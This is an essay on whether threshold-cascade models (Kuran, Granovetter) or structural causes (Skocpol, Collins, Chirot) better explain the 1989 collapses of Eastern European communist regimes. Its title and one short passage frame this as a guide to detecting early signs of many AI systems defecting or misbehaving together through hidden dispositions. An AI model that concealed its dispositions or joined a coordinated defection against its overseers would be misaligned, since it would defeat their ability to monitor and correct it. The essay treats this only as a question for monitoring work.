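# Whether historical evidence can separate threshold cascades from structural causes: the collapses of 1989 and the warning signs of AI defection

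## The collapses of 1989 and the two kinds of explanation

The revolutions of 1989 ended one-party communist rule in six Eastern European countries: Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania. All six belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and communist parties had governed them for about forty years. In April 1989 communists still headed all six governments. By the end of December one-party rule had ended or was ending in all of them, with very little bloodshed except in Romania.

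Hardly anyone saw this coming. In early November Mark Baker, then a reporter for *Business Eastern Europe*, went to Prague and asked whether Czechoslovakia might change soon. Everyone told him it could never happen there, and he wrote an article dismissing the idea. The Berlin Wall opened a couple of days later, and the Czechoslovak government began to fall the week after that. Even in Poland, where the government was already bargaining with its opponents in the spring, almost nobody had imagined the two sides could come together so fast, the historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote at the time.

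Afterwards the collapses came to look inevitable. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (1999), in *The Decay and Breakdown of Communist One-Party Systems*, reviewed scholars' explanations from the following decade and found most of them deterministic, although the profession had not expected the collapses. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly wrote of the French Revolution that it took the world by surprise and was also the inevitable result of a long gestation. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, quotes that passage and asks how both claims can be true. Kuran's paper came out in the spring of 1989, a few months too early to discuss Eastern Europe, and its cases are France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979.

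The puzzle has roughly two possible explanations. Perhaps the regimes were already bound to collapse and people misread the signs. Or perhaps the outcome was open until quite late, and looks inevitable now only because everyone knows how it ended.

### What happened, in order

Poland moved first, according to a chronology that Indiana University Libraries adapted from a volume on US intelligence. In February its government opened talks with Solidarity, the trade union it had driven underground in 1981. On 7 April it legalised the union and agreed to an election in which the opposition could compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and all the seats in the Senate. Voting began on 4 June, and Solidarity won all but one of the freely contested seats, according to Fox News' *Key dates in the collapse of communism across Eastern Europe in 1989*. On 24 August Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a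 longtime Solidarity adviser, became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. Hungary had started taking down the fence on its border with Austria on 2 May. On the evening of 10 September Gyula Horn, the foreign minister, announced on television that East Germans sheltering in Hungary were free to leave for the West, as the historical institute Centropa records, and the border opened to them that night. In Leipzig, prayers for peace at the Nikolaikirche, a city-centre church, grew into weekly Monday demonstrations from 25 September. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched there despite the danger that the army would step in, and the march ended peacefully, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*.

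The East German party then removed its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. On 4 November a million people demonstrated for reform, the largest protest in the country's history according to a Los Angeles Times chronology (1989). On 9 November crowds crossed the Berlin Wall after an official announced new travel rules too early. Bulgaria's party replaced its leader, Todor Zhivkov, the next day. A student demonstration in Prague on 17 November set off the Velvet Revolution. The Czechoslovak party gave up its guaranteed "leading role" on 28 November, and the dissident playwright Václav Havel became president on 29 December. In Romania the revolt began in the provincial city of Timișoara on 16 December (Baker, *The year that changed everything*) and reached the capital, Bucharest, within days. On 25 December a firing squad shot the country's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his wife.

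The collapses of 1989 took rather different forms. Ziblatt (1998) sorted the six countries into pairs: in Poland and Hungary the party negotiated early with opposition elites, in East Germany and Czechoslovakia the regime imploded suddenly, and in Romania and Bulgaria one part of the communist elite pushed out another. Crowds appeared in most of these countries, but a theory about why people join crowds is most relevant to East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and less relevant to a negotiated deal like Poland's.

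### The terms of the argument

A *structural cause* is a slow or outside change in conditions, such as economic decline or the loss of a foreign protector, that weakens a regime whatever any one person does. The historian Mark Kramer reports in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that in the spring of 1989 the Soviet leadership secretly decided not to use its army in Eastern Europe, no matter what became of the governments there. Soviet troops had put down an East German rising in 1953, but the East German government could no longer rely on them in 1989. Nothing any one person did in Leipzig that autumn caused this change.

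A *threshold* is the share of other people who must already be acting before a given person will act. A nurse who would join a march once a tenth of her town was marching has a threshold of 10 percent, and someone who would march alone has a threshold of zero. A *cascade* is a chain in which each group that acts brings in others whose thresholds have now been reached. Suppose ten people in a town of a thousand have a threshold of zero and start marching. Forty others have a threshold of 1 percent, so they join and bring the total to fifty. Another 150 have a threshold of 5 percent, so they join too and bring it to two hundred.

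If those forty people had needed 2 percent instead of 1, the march would have stopped at ten people. Nobody looking at the town the day before could have seen the difference. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, the writer Tom Slee (2012) makes the same point about threshold models in general, which go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He says that very small differences in how thresholds are spread over a population can lead to very different results.

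A cascade's *trigger* is the event that first moves enough people to start it. It can be a trivial event, or several at once. Kuran describes the Russian revolution of February 1917 as starting this way. On one day in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, rumours of a food shortage had put many residents in queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women had left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Together they formed a crowd whose growth drew in more people, and the monarchy fell within four days.

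A *common shock* is an event that affects many people at once, so that they act at the same time without influencing one another. When Horn made the announcement on Hungarian television, a family in Rostock and a family in Erfurt could each have decided that night to leave East Germany without knowing of each other. Many such decisions would have produced a sudden surge in departures, as a cascade would, even though no one was following anyone else. A single event can be both a shock and a trigger if some people respond to the news and others then respond to them.

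*Preference falsification* is Kuran's term for publicly expressing, under social pressure, a preference one does not privately hold. In 1975 the Shah of Iran founded a political party, and most politically important Iranians hurried to join it. After the revolution it emerged that many had privately resented having to join. Kuran cautions that people who served a fallen regime have good reason to claim later that they did so only out of fear. The same caution applies to all evidence of this kind, so we cannot tell from a memoir alone whether the writer misrepresented their views before the revolution or after it.

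*Identification*, a term from statistics, concerns whether we could distinguish one explanation from another if we had unlimited data of the kind available. Imagine a silent film of umbrellas opening one after another along a street. People may be copying those near them, or rain may be moving along the street. If the film is too grainy to show raindrops, another hundred hours of it will not help, because both explanations predict the same pictures. It would help to know whether people under an awning, who could see the other umbrellas but stay dry, opened theirs too.

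The Monday demonstrations raise the same difficulty. Turnout may rise from one week to the next because people join when others have joined the week before. It may also rise because people are reacting independently to a government that is visibly losing control. More accurate turnout figures would not help distinguish these two causes.

### Three positions

The cascade explanation, which Kuran applied to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), is that people joined the protests because others were joining. Many people disliked their governments but hid it, so a modest rise in visible opposition could set off an enormous one, and nobody could have predicted when.

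The structural explanation is that the regimes had already lost what kept them in power, so if one event had not brought them down, another would have. Theda Skocpol is the best-known member of the school that explains revolutions this way. She adopted a line from Wendell Phillips, which *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (Beissinger, 2023) also quotes: "revolutions are not made; they come."

According to the combined explanation, structural change lowers the number of others people need to see acting before they act themselves, and a cascade then determines when the collapse comes. Kalyvas provides a basis for this explanation by distinguishing the decay of a regime, which can take decades, from its breakdown, which in 1989 took weeks.

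Few scholars hold either of the first two positions in a pure form. Kuran grants that even a large jump in the opposition's expected support will not start a revolution unless conditions have already made one possible. Kramer thinks the change in Soviet policy made everything else possible but was far from enough, because the decision was secret, people in the region remembered earlier invasions, and millions of them still had to overcome their fear and go out to protest. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much each factor contributed. It is unclear, for example, whether the same crowds would have achieved anything in 1983, or whether the same governments would have lasted until 1995 if the Leipzig march of 9 October had ended in shooting.

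### What turns on the answer

Someone who believes in structural causes will watch indicators that change over years, such as growth rates, foreign debt, and whether a government's protector still intends to protect it. These may show well in advance that a regime is in trouble, but they are a poor guide to when it will collapse.

If cascades explain the collapses, those figures are much less useful, because a regime can be poor and disliked for decades without falling. An observer would watch for hidden discontent, which is the gap between what people say in public and what they would say in a secret ballot, and for any event that might suddenly show people how many others feel the same. Quiet streets would be weak evidence of stability. In Kuran's model, a government can have the public support of everyone outside the opposition's leadership and still lose all of it after one small disturbance.

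The two beliefs also imply different things about a country that stayed calm: on the structural view its underlying conditions were presumably better, while on the cascade view they may have been the same, with no event to trigger a revolt. Kuran complains that writers who traced Iran's revolution to economic disappointment paid little attention to Turkey, Brazil and India, where the shocks of the 1970s also hurt some groups badly and no revolution followed.

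Hidden discontent is hard to measure, but Kuran thought it possible, and mentioned promising work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, on detecting shifts in private opinion and the pressures that keep it private. Even with a good measure, announcing that a country is ripe for revolution might start one, or might alarm the government into preventing one. In the second case, the forecast would look wrong even if it had been right when made.

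People looking for early signs that many AI systems might begin to misbehave together face the same choice. They can track slow changes in the systems' working conditions, or search for hidden dispositions and the events that could reveal them.

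## The cascade explanation: people joined because others joined

If people join a protest because others have joined it, we could not work out how many took part just from a perfect record of what everyone wanted. We would also need to know how each person's decision affected other people's. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) presents a simple model of this for choices with two options, such as whether to riot, go on strike or walk out of a lecture. Kuran later applied the idea to revolutions and added an account of where people's thresholds come from.

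### Two crowds in a square

In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 would break a window alone. The person with threshold 1 would then join, and those two would be enough to bring in the person with threshold 2. This would continue until all hundred were rioting.

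If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. The other ninety-nine people are the same as in the first crowd. Yet newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

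The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting a moment later will be F(r):

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The riot stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r, because everyone willing to join a riot of that size has already joined. For a cascade to reach the whole population, F(r) must therefore be greater than r at every level below 100 percent. The first crowd meets this condition because whenever k people are rioting, k + 1 people have a threshold of k or less. The second crowd fails it at k = 1, where only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

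How many people join depends on the *threshold distribution*, meaning how thresholds are spread over the population, and the average threshold can be a very poor guide to the outcome. Granovetter considered a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are bunched fairly closely around that average, about six people riot at most. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly a hundred. The average person is no angrier or braver than before, but there are now enough people with very low thresholds to bring in those in the middle.

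Chance also plays a part. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first crowd, and a random hundred residents gather. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. There is a further 14 percent chance that exactly one has a threshold of zero and nobody has a threshold of 1 percent, so that one person riots alone. About half of all such gatherings therefore end with one rioter or none, even though everyone would join if the whole city gathered. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories by chance alone.

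Friendships also affect who joins. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent will stay out of a riot that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined. But suppose she has 20 friends there, 15 of them are rioting, and she gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. She in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and she joins. Such ties can also keep riots small. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated them for the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter. A cascade that includes everyone is therefore rather fragile, even in a crowd whose thresholds seem perfectly arranged for one.

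### Where Kuran's thresholds come from

Granovetter starts with people's thresholds and mostly leaves aside where those come from. Kuran derives them from a choice between honesty and safety. He presented his model to the Public Choice Society in San Francisco in March 1988, twenty months before the Berlin Wall opened, so he cannot have designed it to fit 1989, though he did have France, Russia and Iran in mind.

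In the model, a government at 0 on a scale of political positions competes with an opposition at 1. Everyone outside the two leaderships has a private preference somewhere on the scale, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is the position they admit to. Political power depends on the public preferences, and some people's count for more than others'. For example, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in an isolated region.

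People who publicly side with either camp gain benefits such as companionship, protection or a sense of importance, and they gain more from a larger camp. Hiding what they think also makes people uncomfortable, and the discomfort grows the further their public position is from their private one. In a later interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it, and that many would stop if some others went first.

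Take a teacher whose private preference is x, and who expects a share S of the population to support the opposition. Her two options are worth:

V(government) = f_gov(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

V(opposition) = f_opp(S) + N(x)

Here f_gov and f_opp are the rewards for being known as a supporter of each camp, and N is the satisfaction she gets from being honest. As S grows, siding with the government becomes less attractive and siding with the opposition more so. She switches when the second line exceeds the first.

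In the simplest case all three quantities rise one for one, so the two lines are equal when S = 1 − x. If the teacher's private preference is 0.7, she will come out against the government once she expects 30 percent of the population to do so. A colleague with a private preference of 0.2 would rather keep the government, but he will change sides once he expects 80 percent opposition. Kuran calls the general version of this relationship the *threshold function*. It gives the private preference above which people will side with the opposition, for each level of expected opposition.

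Neither equation includes the benefits of living under a better government. Kuran leaves them out on purpose, because one teacher has almost no influence on who governs and so treats the outcome as given. The economist Gordon Tullock had already made the same assumption but did not include the discomfort of dishonesty, so in his theory people desert a regime as soon as they would benefit from doing so. Kuran's version explains why the Shah of Iran's supporters left him at different times and why some held out, at great risk, even after he had fallen, because those who most sincerely preferred him would have suffered most from pretending otherwise.

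Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* is on the same theme. The New Republic's review, which has the same title, calls the psychology crude but says it casts light on many things. That seems fair. The equation puts a secret policeman's threat and a neighbour's disapproval in the same term, and it leaves out people who protest because they are furious.

### Resting points and tipping points

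Support for the opposition settles only when people's expectations match what they then see. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone expects 70 percent of the population to support the opposition, but with that expectation, only 20 percent find it worthwhile to do so. People lower their expectations, still fewer speak out, and opposition falls back to zero. Zero is an *equilibrium*, a level at which expected and actual support are the same, so nobody has a reason to change sides. It is stable because small movements away from it die out.

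A society can have several equilibria. If two are stable, an unstable one lies between them. This is the *tipping point*. Opposition dies away below it and grows by itself above it. Kuran works through a series of imaginary societies, four of which start with no public opposition.

| Condition of the society | Public opposition now | Tipping point | Opposition after a cascade | Revolutionary potential |
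|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little private discontent | 0% | none | no cascade possible | 0 |
| More private discontent | 0% | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| As above, and opposing has become more rewarding | 0% | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| As above, with still more private discontent | 0% | 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

The last column shows Kuran's measure of *revolutionary potential*, which is the possible jump minus the push needed to start it, as a fraction of the largest possible jump. In the third society, if an incident convinces people that more than a fifth of the population supports the opposition, the most discontented publicly join it first. Slightly less discontented people then follow them, and so on until nobody publicly supports the government. In the first society, the same incident would have no such effect.

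All four societies look the same from outside, since everybody in them publicly supports the government. Only the first government is secure.

The last row also shows why discontent is not enough to produce open opposition. A fifth of that population privately agrees with the opposition completely, yet nobody says so, because each of them would be speaking alone. Kuran says that theories tracing revolutions to poverty or disappointment overlook this. He cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with hardship. The finding counts against a simple theory that misery causes revolt, but it does not by itself show that people were waiting for one another, since many other things could have kept miserable people at home.

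### Why a surprise can look inevitable afterwards

Discontented people who fear their government keep quiet, and so they mislead foreign observers, the government and each other. Even opposition leaders may not know how much support they have. Kuran reports that in the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the Shah's fall while telling close associates that the Shah would probably survive.

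Sunstein (2019), in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*, is more pessimistic still, arguing that revolutions would be practically impossible to foresee even if we could observe everyone's private preferences and thresholds, because we would also have to anticipate which social interactions would set people off.

Once a government has fallen, people no longer need to hide their grievances and have good reason to exaggerate them, so historians suddenly have a great deal of evidence of how hated the old regime was. Kuran thinks they can find support in it for almost any theory of revolution. For example, historians looking for a rising workers' movement before the Russian revolution of 1917 point to the many strikes of the preceding decades. Kuran replies that there were far fewer strikes in the last of those decades than in the one before it.

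Kuran also draws on experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who had learned how something turned out overestimated what they and others could have known beforehand. Training reduced the error but did not remove it. Kuran applies this result to historians, and adds that people tend to look for large causes of large events, so a long economic decline seems a more fitting explanation for the end of a dynasty than a food queue and a badly chosen garrison.

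This explains how an avoidable collapse could come to look inevitable, but it does not show that any particular collapse was avoidable. People may exaggerate how predictable an event was even when it was bound to happen.

### The model applied to Eastern Europe

Kuran's 1991 article *Now out of Never* applies this reasoning to 1989. East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule had made their governments look invincible, which kept others from protesting.

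Some of the article's evidence for this concealment predates the collapse, which matters because people's later accounts of their own opinions are suspect. It cites "The Power of the Powerless", an essay from the late 1970s in which Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan, but he could get into trouble for not displaying it, and his sign adds to the pressure on every other shopkeeper. Havel was a dissident with an obvious interest in believing that support for the regime was hollow, but he wrote the essay before the revolution, so its success could not have influenced his account.

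The Czechoslovak government conducted opinion polls but kept the results secret. Every issue of its official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that the contents were not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Citizens could therefore judge how many others were unhappy only by what they saw in the street.

In Kuran's model, the peaceful march in Leipzig on 9 October would have led onlookers to expect a larger share of the population to oppose the government. It would also have made supporting the government less rewarding, because a government that does not shoot protesters protects its supporters less and gives its opponents less to fear. People who had found the September protests too small to join now saw enough others protesting. If they then joined, they brought the protests closer to the size that more cautious people needed to see.

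The same reasoning can apply across borders. A student in Prague in mid-November had watched the East German government give way, and might reasonably have concluded that protest was less dangerous than it had been in the summer. The model covers only one country, and adding this cross-border influence makes the cascade harder to identify, because news from Berlin might move many Czechs at once, before any of them had seen another Czech protest.

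*Now out of Never* also suggests that the speed of the cascade helped it succeed. If it had moved more slowly, conservatives in the Soviet Union might have had time to remove its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and send in the Red Army. If so, the Soviet Union held back partly because the crowds grew so quickly. This is hard to check because it depends on what Gorbachev's opponents would have done with a few more months.

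Kuran published the model before the collapses of 1989, which gives it some support, but not much. He had described how an apparently secure government could collapse in weeks, and several then did, but he had not said that Eastern Europe would be next or that anything would happen in 1989. In his 1991 article, he predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. He returned to that claim in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995), his contribution to a journal symposium. The sociologist Randall Collins, who was more hopeful about prediction, also contributed.

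The political scientist Susanne Lohmann later adapted the model, treating the size of a demonstration as information about how bad the government is. The writer Slee traces talk of "Twitter revolutions" in the Arab world to the same family of theories.

### Whether thresholds explain anything

Suppose a woman in Leipzig stayed at home on 2 October and marched on 9 October. A threshold theorist will say that the earlier crowd was too small for her and the later one was large enough. But if the only evidence for her threshold is that she marched on the 9th, citing it only restates when she joined and cannot explain why she joined then.

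The breadth of the theory makes this worse, because an idea that fits so many different cases might fit anything. In their re-examination of Granovetter's model, Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have applied related models to audience booing, crime sprees, school shootings, failed share offerings and the Leipzig demonstrations.

Granovetter acknowledged that inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they act is a "tautological procedure" without much explanatory power. He proposed using it only as a first step. Researchers could then look for characteristics, such as age or education, that go with low or high thresholds, and use them to predict what will happen elsewhere.

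David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of the month when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 of the villages to work out how women's thresholds related to their characteristics, then predicted what would happen in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many of its predictions then almost exactly right.

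This is a real test because the model could have failed it. Granovetter himself urges caution about the result, because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the period began and were too closely tied to the thresholds to explain them. The test would also be difficult to repeat for 1989. Dozier had five villages to work with, but there was only one East Germany, and Czechoslovakia was a poor substitute because its people already knew what had happened next door.

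Granovetter also says that if nearly everyone's threshold were either 0 or 100 percent, people would not be responding to one another, and the model would be of little interest. This would be true of Leipzig if each marcher had come out because of the news from Hungary and would have done so even if no one else had.

Kuran has a better answer to the charge of circularity, because his thresholds depend on things that we can in principle measure separately. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that someone who joins a riot shows that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but not necessarily that he wants a change of government. To learn whether he wants one, we have to ask him in a way that lets him answer safely. We can also find out what happened to people who opposed the government openly. With both pieces of information, we could estimate people's thresholds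 before they acted and then check whether they acted in the expected order.

Without those measurements, the model can fit too many outcomes. The 1989 paper implies that new revolutionary governments have reason to repress even their own supporters, since they have just seen how quickly apparent loyalty can vanish. France, Russia and Iran fit this well, but Poland and Czechoslovakia do not, because their new governments held free elections. A defender of the model could say that few people there privately wanted the communists back, so the new leaders had less to fear. That may well be true, but this claim about private opinion needs its own evidence.

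### Whether people bring a threshold with them

After studying the Iranian revolution, the sociologist Charles Kurzman came to doubt that this kind of explanation can work at all. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues that confusion dominates people's experience of a revolution. They act largely on their best guesses about what others are about to do, and these guesses can change suddenly, in ways that neither they nor observers could predict. He also argues that explaining an event means claiming that we would have expected it if we had known the causes at the time. If the participants themselves did not know from one day to the next what they would do, then perhaps there were no causes that would have led us to expect the revolution.

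This is a serious objection to the idea that people's thresholds are set in advance. It suggests that a man in Tehran may have become willing to march, or lost his nerve, because of what he heard and saw that morning, rather than arriving at the demonstration already needing, say, 20 percent of the city to be there.

Part of the reply is that threshold models do not require a person's threshold to stay fixed for life. Granovetter says that people do not carry a riot threshold from one riot to the next. A threshold depends on the costs and benefits of the particular situation, and it only has to last until the crowd reaches its final size. He also thinks people tend to mistake a change in behaviour for a change in disposition. On his account, members of a lynch mob who seem transformed arrived ready to take part if enough others did.

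Kuran's model also separates a person's threshold from their guess about how many others will act. Someone with a threshold of 30 percent might expect 10 percent of people to act on Monday, 40 percent on Tuesday after hearing a rumour, and 15 percent on Wednesday. They would change their mind twice in three days, and would probably remember the week as confusing, though their threshold never changed. Much of what Kurzman describes could therefore happen in a threshold model. The guesses drive the cascade, and their instability is one reason nobody predicts it.

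Kuran greatly oversimplifies people's guesses by assuming that everyone has the same expectation of the opposition's size. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation that relaxes this assumption. Its designers first had to fill in details Kuran had left open. They then looked at how much citizens with stronger and weaker inclinations to speak out know about the rest of the system. Cascades can occur in the simulation but are rare, and their likelihood depends on that knowledge.

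The reply does not cover every case. Granovetter accepts that events can also change thresholds. When police arrive in force, some people become more frightened, and others with strong convictions may become keener to stay. He says this does not invalidate the model, which is true, but it reduces what we can learn from it. If the sight of the police on 9 October made thousands of people in Leipzig more determined than they had been that morning, even a perfect survey of their thresholds on 8 October would not have predicted the march. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to ask the same people several times during the protests how many others would have to be protesting before they joined.

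## The structural explanation: the regimes had lost the means to survive

Scholars who explain 1989 structurally look first at what the governments could still do, and regard the protests as the last stage of a collapse already under way. They reason that a government can survive a very large crowd if it can pay its police, command its army and call on a foreign protector. Once it loses these abilities, it may fall to a small crowd or give up before one forms.

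### Weak states and angry peasants

In *France, Russia, China*, Skocpol compared the three revolutions of her title with Japan and Germany, which modernised without a social revolution, and with Prussia in 1848 and Russia in 1905, where revolutions began but failed. Peasants in all these societies nearly always resented their landlords and the state's officials, so resentment cannot explain why only a few of the societies had revolutions. Skocpol's answer, in a phrase she borrows from the historian Christopher Lasch, is that "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution".

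In Skocpol's account, the weakness usually starts when a more modern rival threatens the country and the government needs money for a better army. The reforms that would raise the money would hurt the landowners, who can often block them because the government relies on landowners to control the countryside. Under enough foreign pressure, the administration and the army stop working. Peasant revolts that soldiers would once have put down now succeed, and organised revolutionaries have little influence until this point. Skocpol doesn't think every such government was doomed. Russia was industrialising quite successfully, and she suggests it might have followed Germany's path if it could have stayed out of the First World War.

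Snyder and Tilly's finding about France, which Kuran uses against theories that trace revolt to misery, therefore does not weaken her theory. A government that fell to a crowd while its army and administration were in good order would be better evidence against it.

### The theory applied to Eastern Europe

Skocpol wrote about agricultural societies, and East Germany in 1989 had no landlords and hardly any peasants. Two parts of her argument still apply fairly well: the privileged group that blocks reform and the pressure from abroad.

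In Eastern Europe, factory managers made up much of the privileged group. *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?* (Chirot, 1990) describes managers who succeeded through high output, full employment and political connections, and had little reason to care whether anyone wanted what they made. When their governments borrowed from the West to buy new technology, the managers used their influence to direct investment into obsolete plants. Poland and Hungary also spent some of the loans on consumer goods to keep people content. When the loans fell due, prices had to rise, and people responded with unrest, especially in Poland.

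Chirot doubts that any available policy would have saved the regimes. Romania returned to strict Stalinism, Hungary half reformed its economy, and Poland hesitated, but all three governments fell. He thinks freezing reform after 1968 was right from the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's point of view, because loosening control would have ended communist rule sooner.

The outside pressure on the East European governments came from the loss of a foreign protector, whereas the governments Skocpol studied broke down because foreign powers threatened them. Soviet troops had rescued communist rule in East Germany in 1953, in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once Moscow had decided not to do so again, a structural theorist would expect all the governments that depended on it to become vulnerable at about the same time, regardless of their economic policies or how brave their citizens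 were.

This explanation fits 1989 well, especially in Poland and Hungary, where the ruling parties bargained away their power without first facing crowds like Leipzig's. It also implies that communist governments with their own means of coercion had a better chance of surviving, and those of China, Cuba and North Korea did survive. Albania fits less well. It had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and had no Soviet protection to lose, but communist rule ended there too, a little later. Albanians had by then seen the other governments fall, so imitation may explain their case better than the loss of a protector does.

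Chirot himself concludes that economic trouble cannot be the whole explanation. The East European states had not lost a war or suffered a famine or severe depression, and their armies and police forces still functioned. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were rich by world standards and looked like failures only beside the most advanced capitalist countries. Chirot knows of no earlier revolution in such conditions. He argues that elites and a good part of the public must also have stopped believing that the system was morally right.

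That may be true, but it changes the argument considerably. We can count soldiers and debts without asking anybody's opinion, but people in a dictatorship tend to hide a loss of belief. A structural explanation that depends on a loss of belief also needs evidence that the belief had already gone, such as opinion surveys from before the collapse.

### Randall Collins's forecast

Most structural explanations of 1989 date from after the event, when everyone knew what they had to explain. The sociologist Randall Collins had a theory in print in 1978, applied it to the Soviet Union in 1980, and gave lectures on the result that year at Yale and elsewhere. The written version, "The Future Decline of the Russian Empire", came out in 1986. The fullest account of the forecast is by the Polish philosopher Krzysztof Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* ("On two forecasts of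 the fall of real socialism"), who lists five principles behind it:

- Larger and richer states expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. Total population and total output matter here, and income per head does not.
- States at the edge of a region, with few neighbours and natural borders, have an advantage over states in the middle. Collins calls them marchland states.
- States in the middle tend to break up when they face several enemies at once, as medieval Germany and Italy did.
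- Marchland states absorb the states in the middle or turn them into buffers.
- An empire disintegrates when holding its territory costs more than it can afford. Ruling foreign peoples makes this worse, because it feeds national resentments and lowers the army's morale.

Collins later revised the list. Ian Welsh's *Collins Five Principles Of The Expansion And Collapse of Nations* summarises the version in Collins's 1999 book *Macrohistory*, where the fourth principle concerns arms races and showdown wars between the few remaining large powers.

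Russia had grown for centuries because the first two principles favoured it. Moscow began as a small state near the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement, with fewer neighbours than its rivals, and later had largely empty Siberia behind it. By the Cold War it had expanded so far that it was no longer at the edge, with NATO, the American-led alliance, on one side and a hostile China on the other. According to Collins's figures for the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies had 478 million people, against 493 million in the NATO countries and 960 million in China. NATO's output was nearly four times the Soviet bloc's. The Soviet side had 5.5 million soldiers, against its opponents' 9.3 million.

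Collins concluded that the Soviet Union would eventually break up into smaller countries. The break-up would begin only after a military defeat or a political crisis, but would then accelerate. It would follow the borders of the ethnic republics, because these already had their own governments on paper, which could gain real power as soon as Moscow weakened.

Accounts of his time frame differ. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, puts it at thirty to fifty years. Brzechczyn quotes a passage from the 1986 text in which Collins expects the fragmentation to last through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. Perhaps one figure is for the start of the collapse and the other for the whole process. Either way, Collins expected a much slower collapse. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991, eleven years after his lectures. He was right about the breakup, the borders,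 and a crisis at the centre coming first, but he had not said what the crisis would be or when it would come.

Hardly anyone liked Collins's forecast in 1980. Brzechczyn reports that liberals thought Collins sounded like an American chief of staff, while Russian dissidents did not want to hear that the Soviet Union was weak because they feared American politicians would relax. According to Hall (1998), in *On collapse of USSR*, specialists on the Soviet Union thought he was nuts.

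It is harder to decide how much Collins's successful prediction proves. The sociologist Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, accepted that Collins had predicted the collapse but thought he might have been lucky, and was not convinced by his explanation. Tsirel thinks Collins identified an important cause but not the most important one. Tsirel's own view is that the main cause was Marxist theory's requirement that the socialist countries win economically, when they were losing.

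Collins's theory is still harder to credit because Leszek Nowak, a Polish philosopher, also predicted in 1980 that Soviet-type socialism would end, using a theory that was almost the reverse. Nowak thought that competing rulers keep extending their control over society until citizens revolt. The revolt fails and the rulers punish the rebels, but also make concessions to prevent another. The next revolt is larger and wins more. Brzechczyn matches this pattern to Poland, where the government conceded private farming and a public role for the Catholic Church after the workers' rising of 1956, tolerated an organised opposition after the strikes of 1976, and accepted independent trade unions in 1980.

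Collins argued that citizens became important only after rivalry between states had weakened the government, while Nowak argued that citizens had been weakening it themselves for decades. Both correctly expected the system to end, so we cannot use the accuracy of their forecasts to determine which process caused the collapse.

Collins had also ruled out a popular revolution against a state that was still strong. He thought surveillance and indoctrination had led most Soviet citizens to accept the official ideology. Kuran would say that Collins mistook public preferences for private ones. The mistake barely affected the forecast, because Collins expected the state to fail first, but it would have misled anyone who used his theory to predict how citizens would behave once the state failed.

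### Two kinds of revolution

Collins (2013) gives crowds a larger role in a later essay, *Tipping Point Revolutions and State Breakdown Revolutions*. In a *tipping-point revolution*, peaceful crowds grow until the rulers lose their nerve and their supporters change sides. A *state-breakdown revolution* requires three conditions, in causal order. First, the state runs so short of money that it can no longer rely on its own officials and soldiers. Then the people who run the state and the people who profit from it block each other's solutions. Finally, mass protest breaks out when the government is already too weak to enforce order.

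Collins thinks tipping-point revolutions are common and usually disappointing. In February 1848 a Paris crowd brought down the French monarchy in three days. By June the new government's army was killing workers in the streets. In December voters elected Napoleon's nephew president, and he later made himself emperor.

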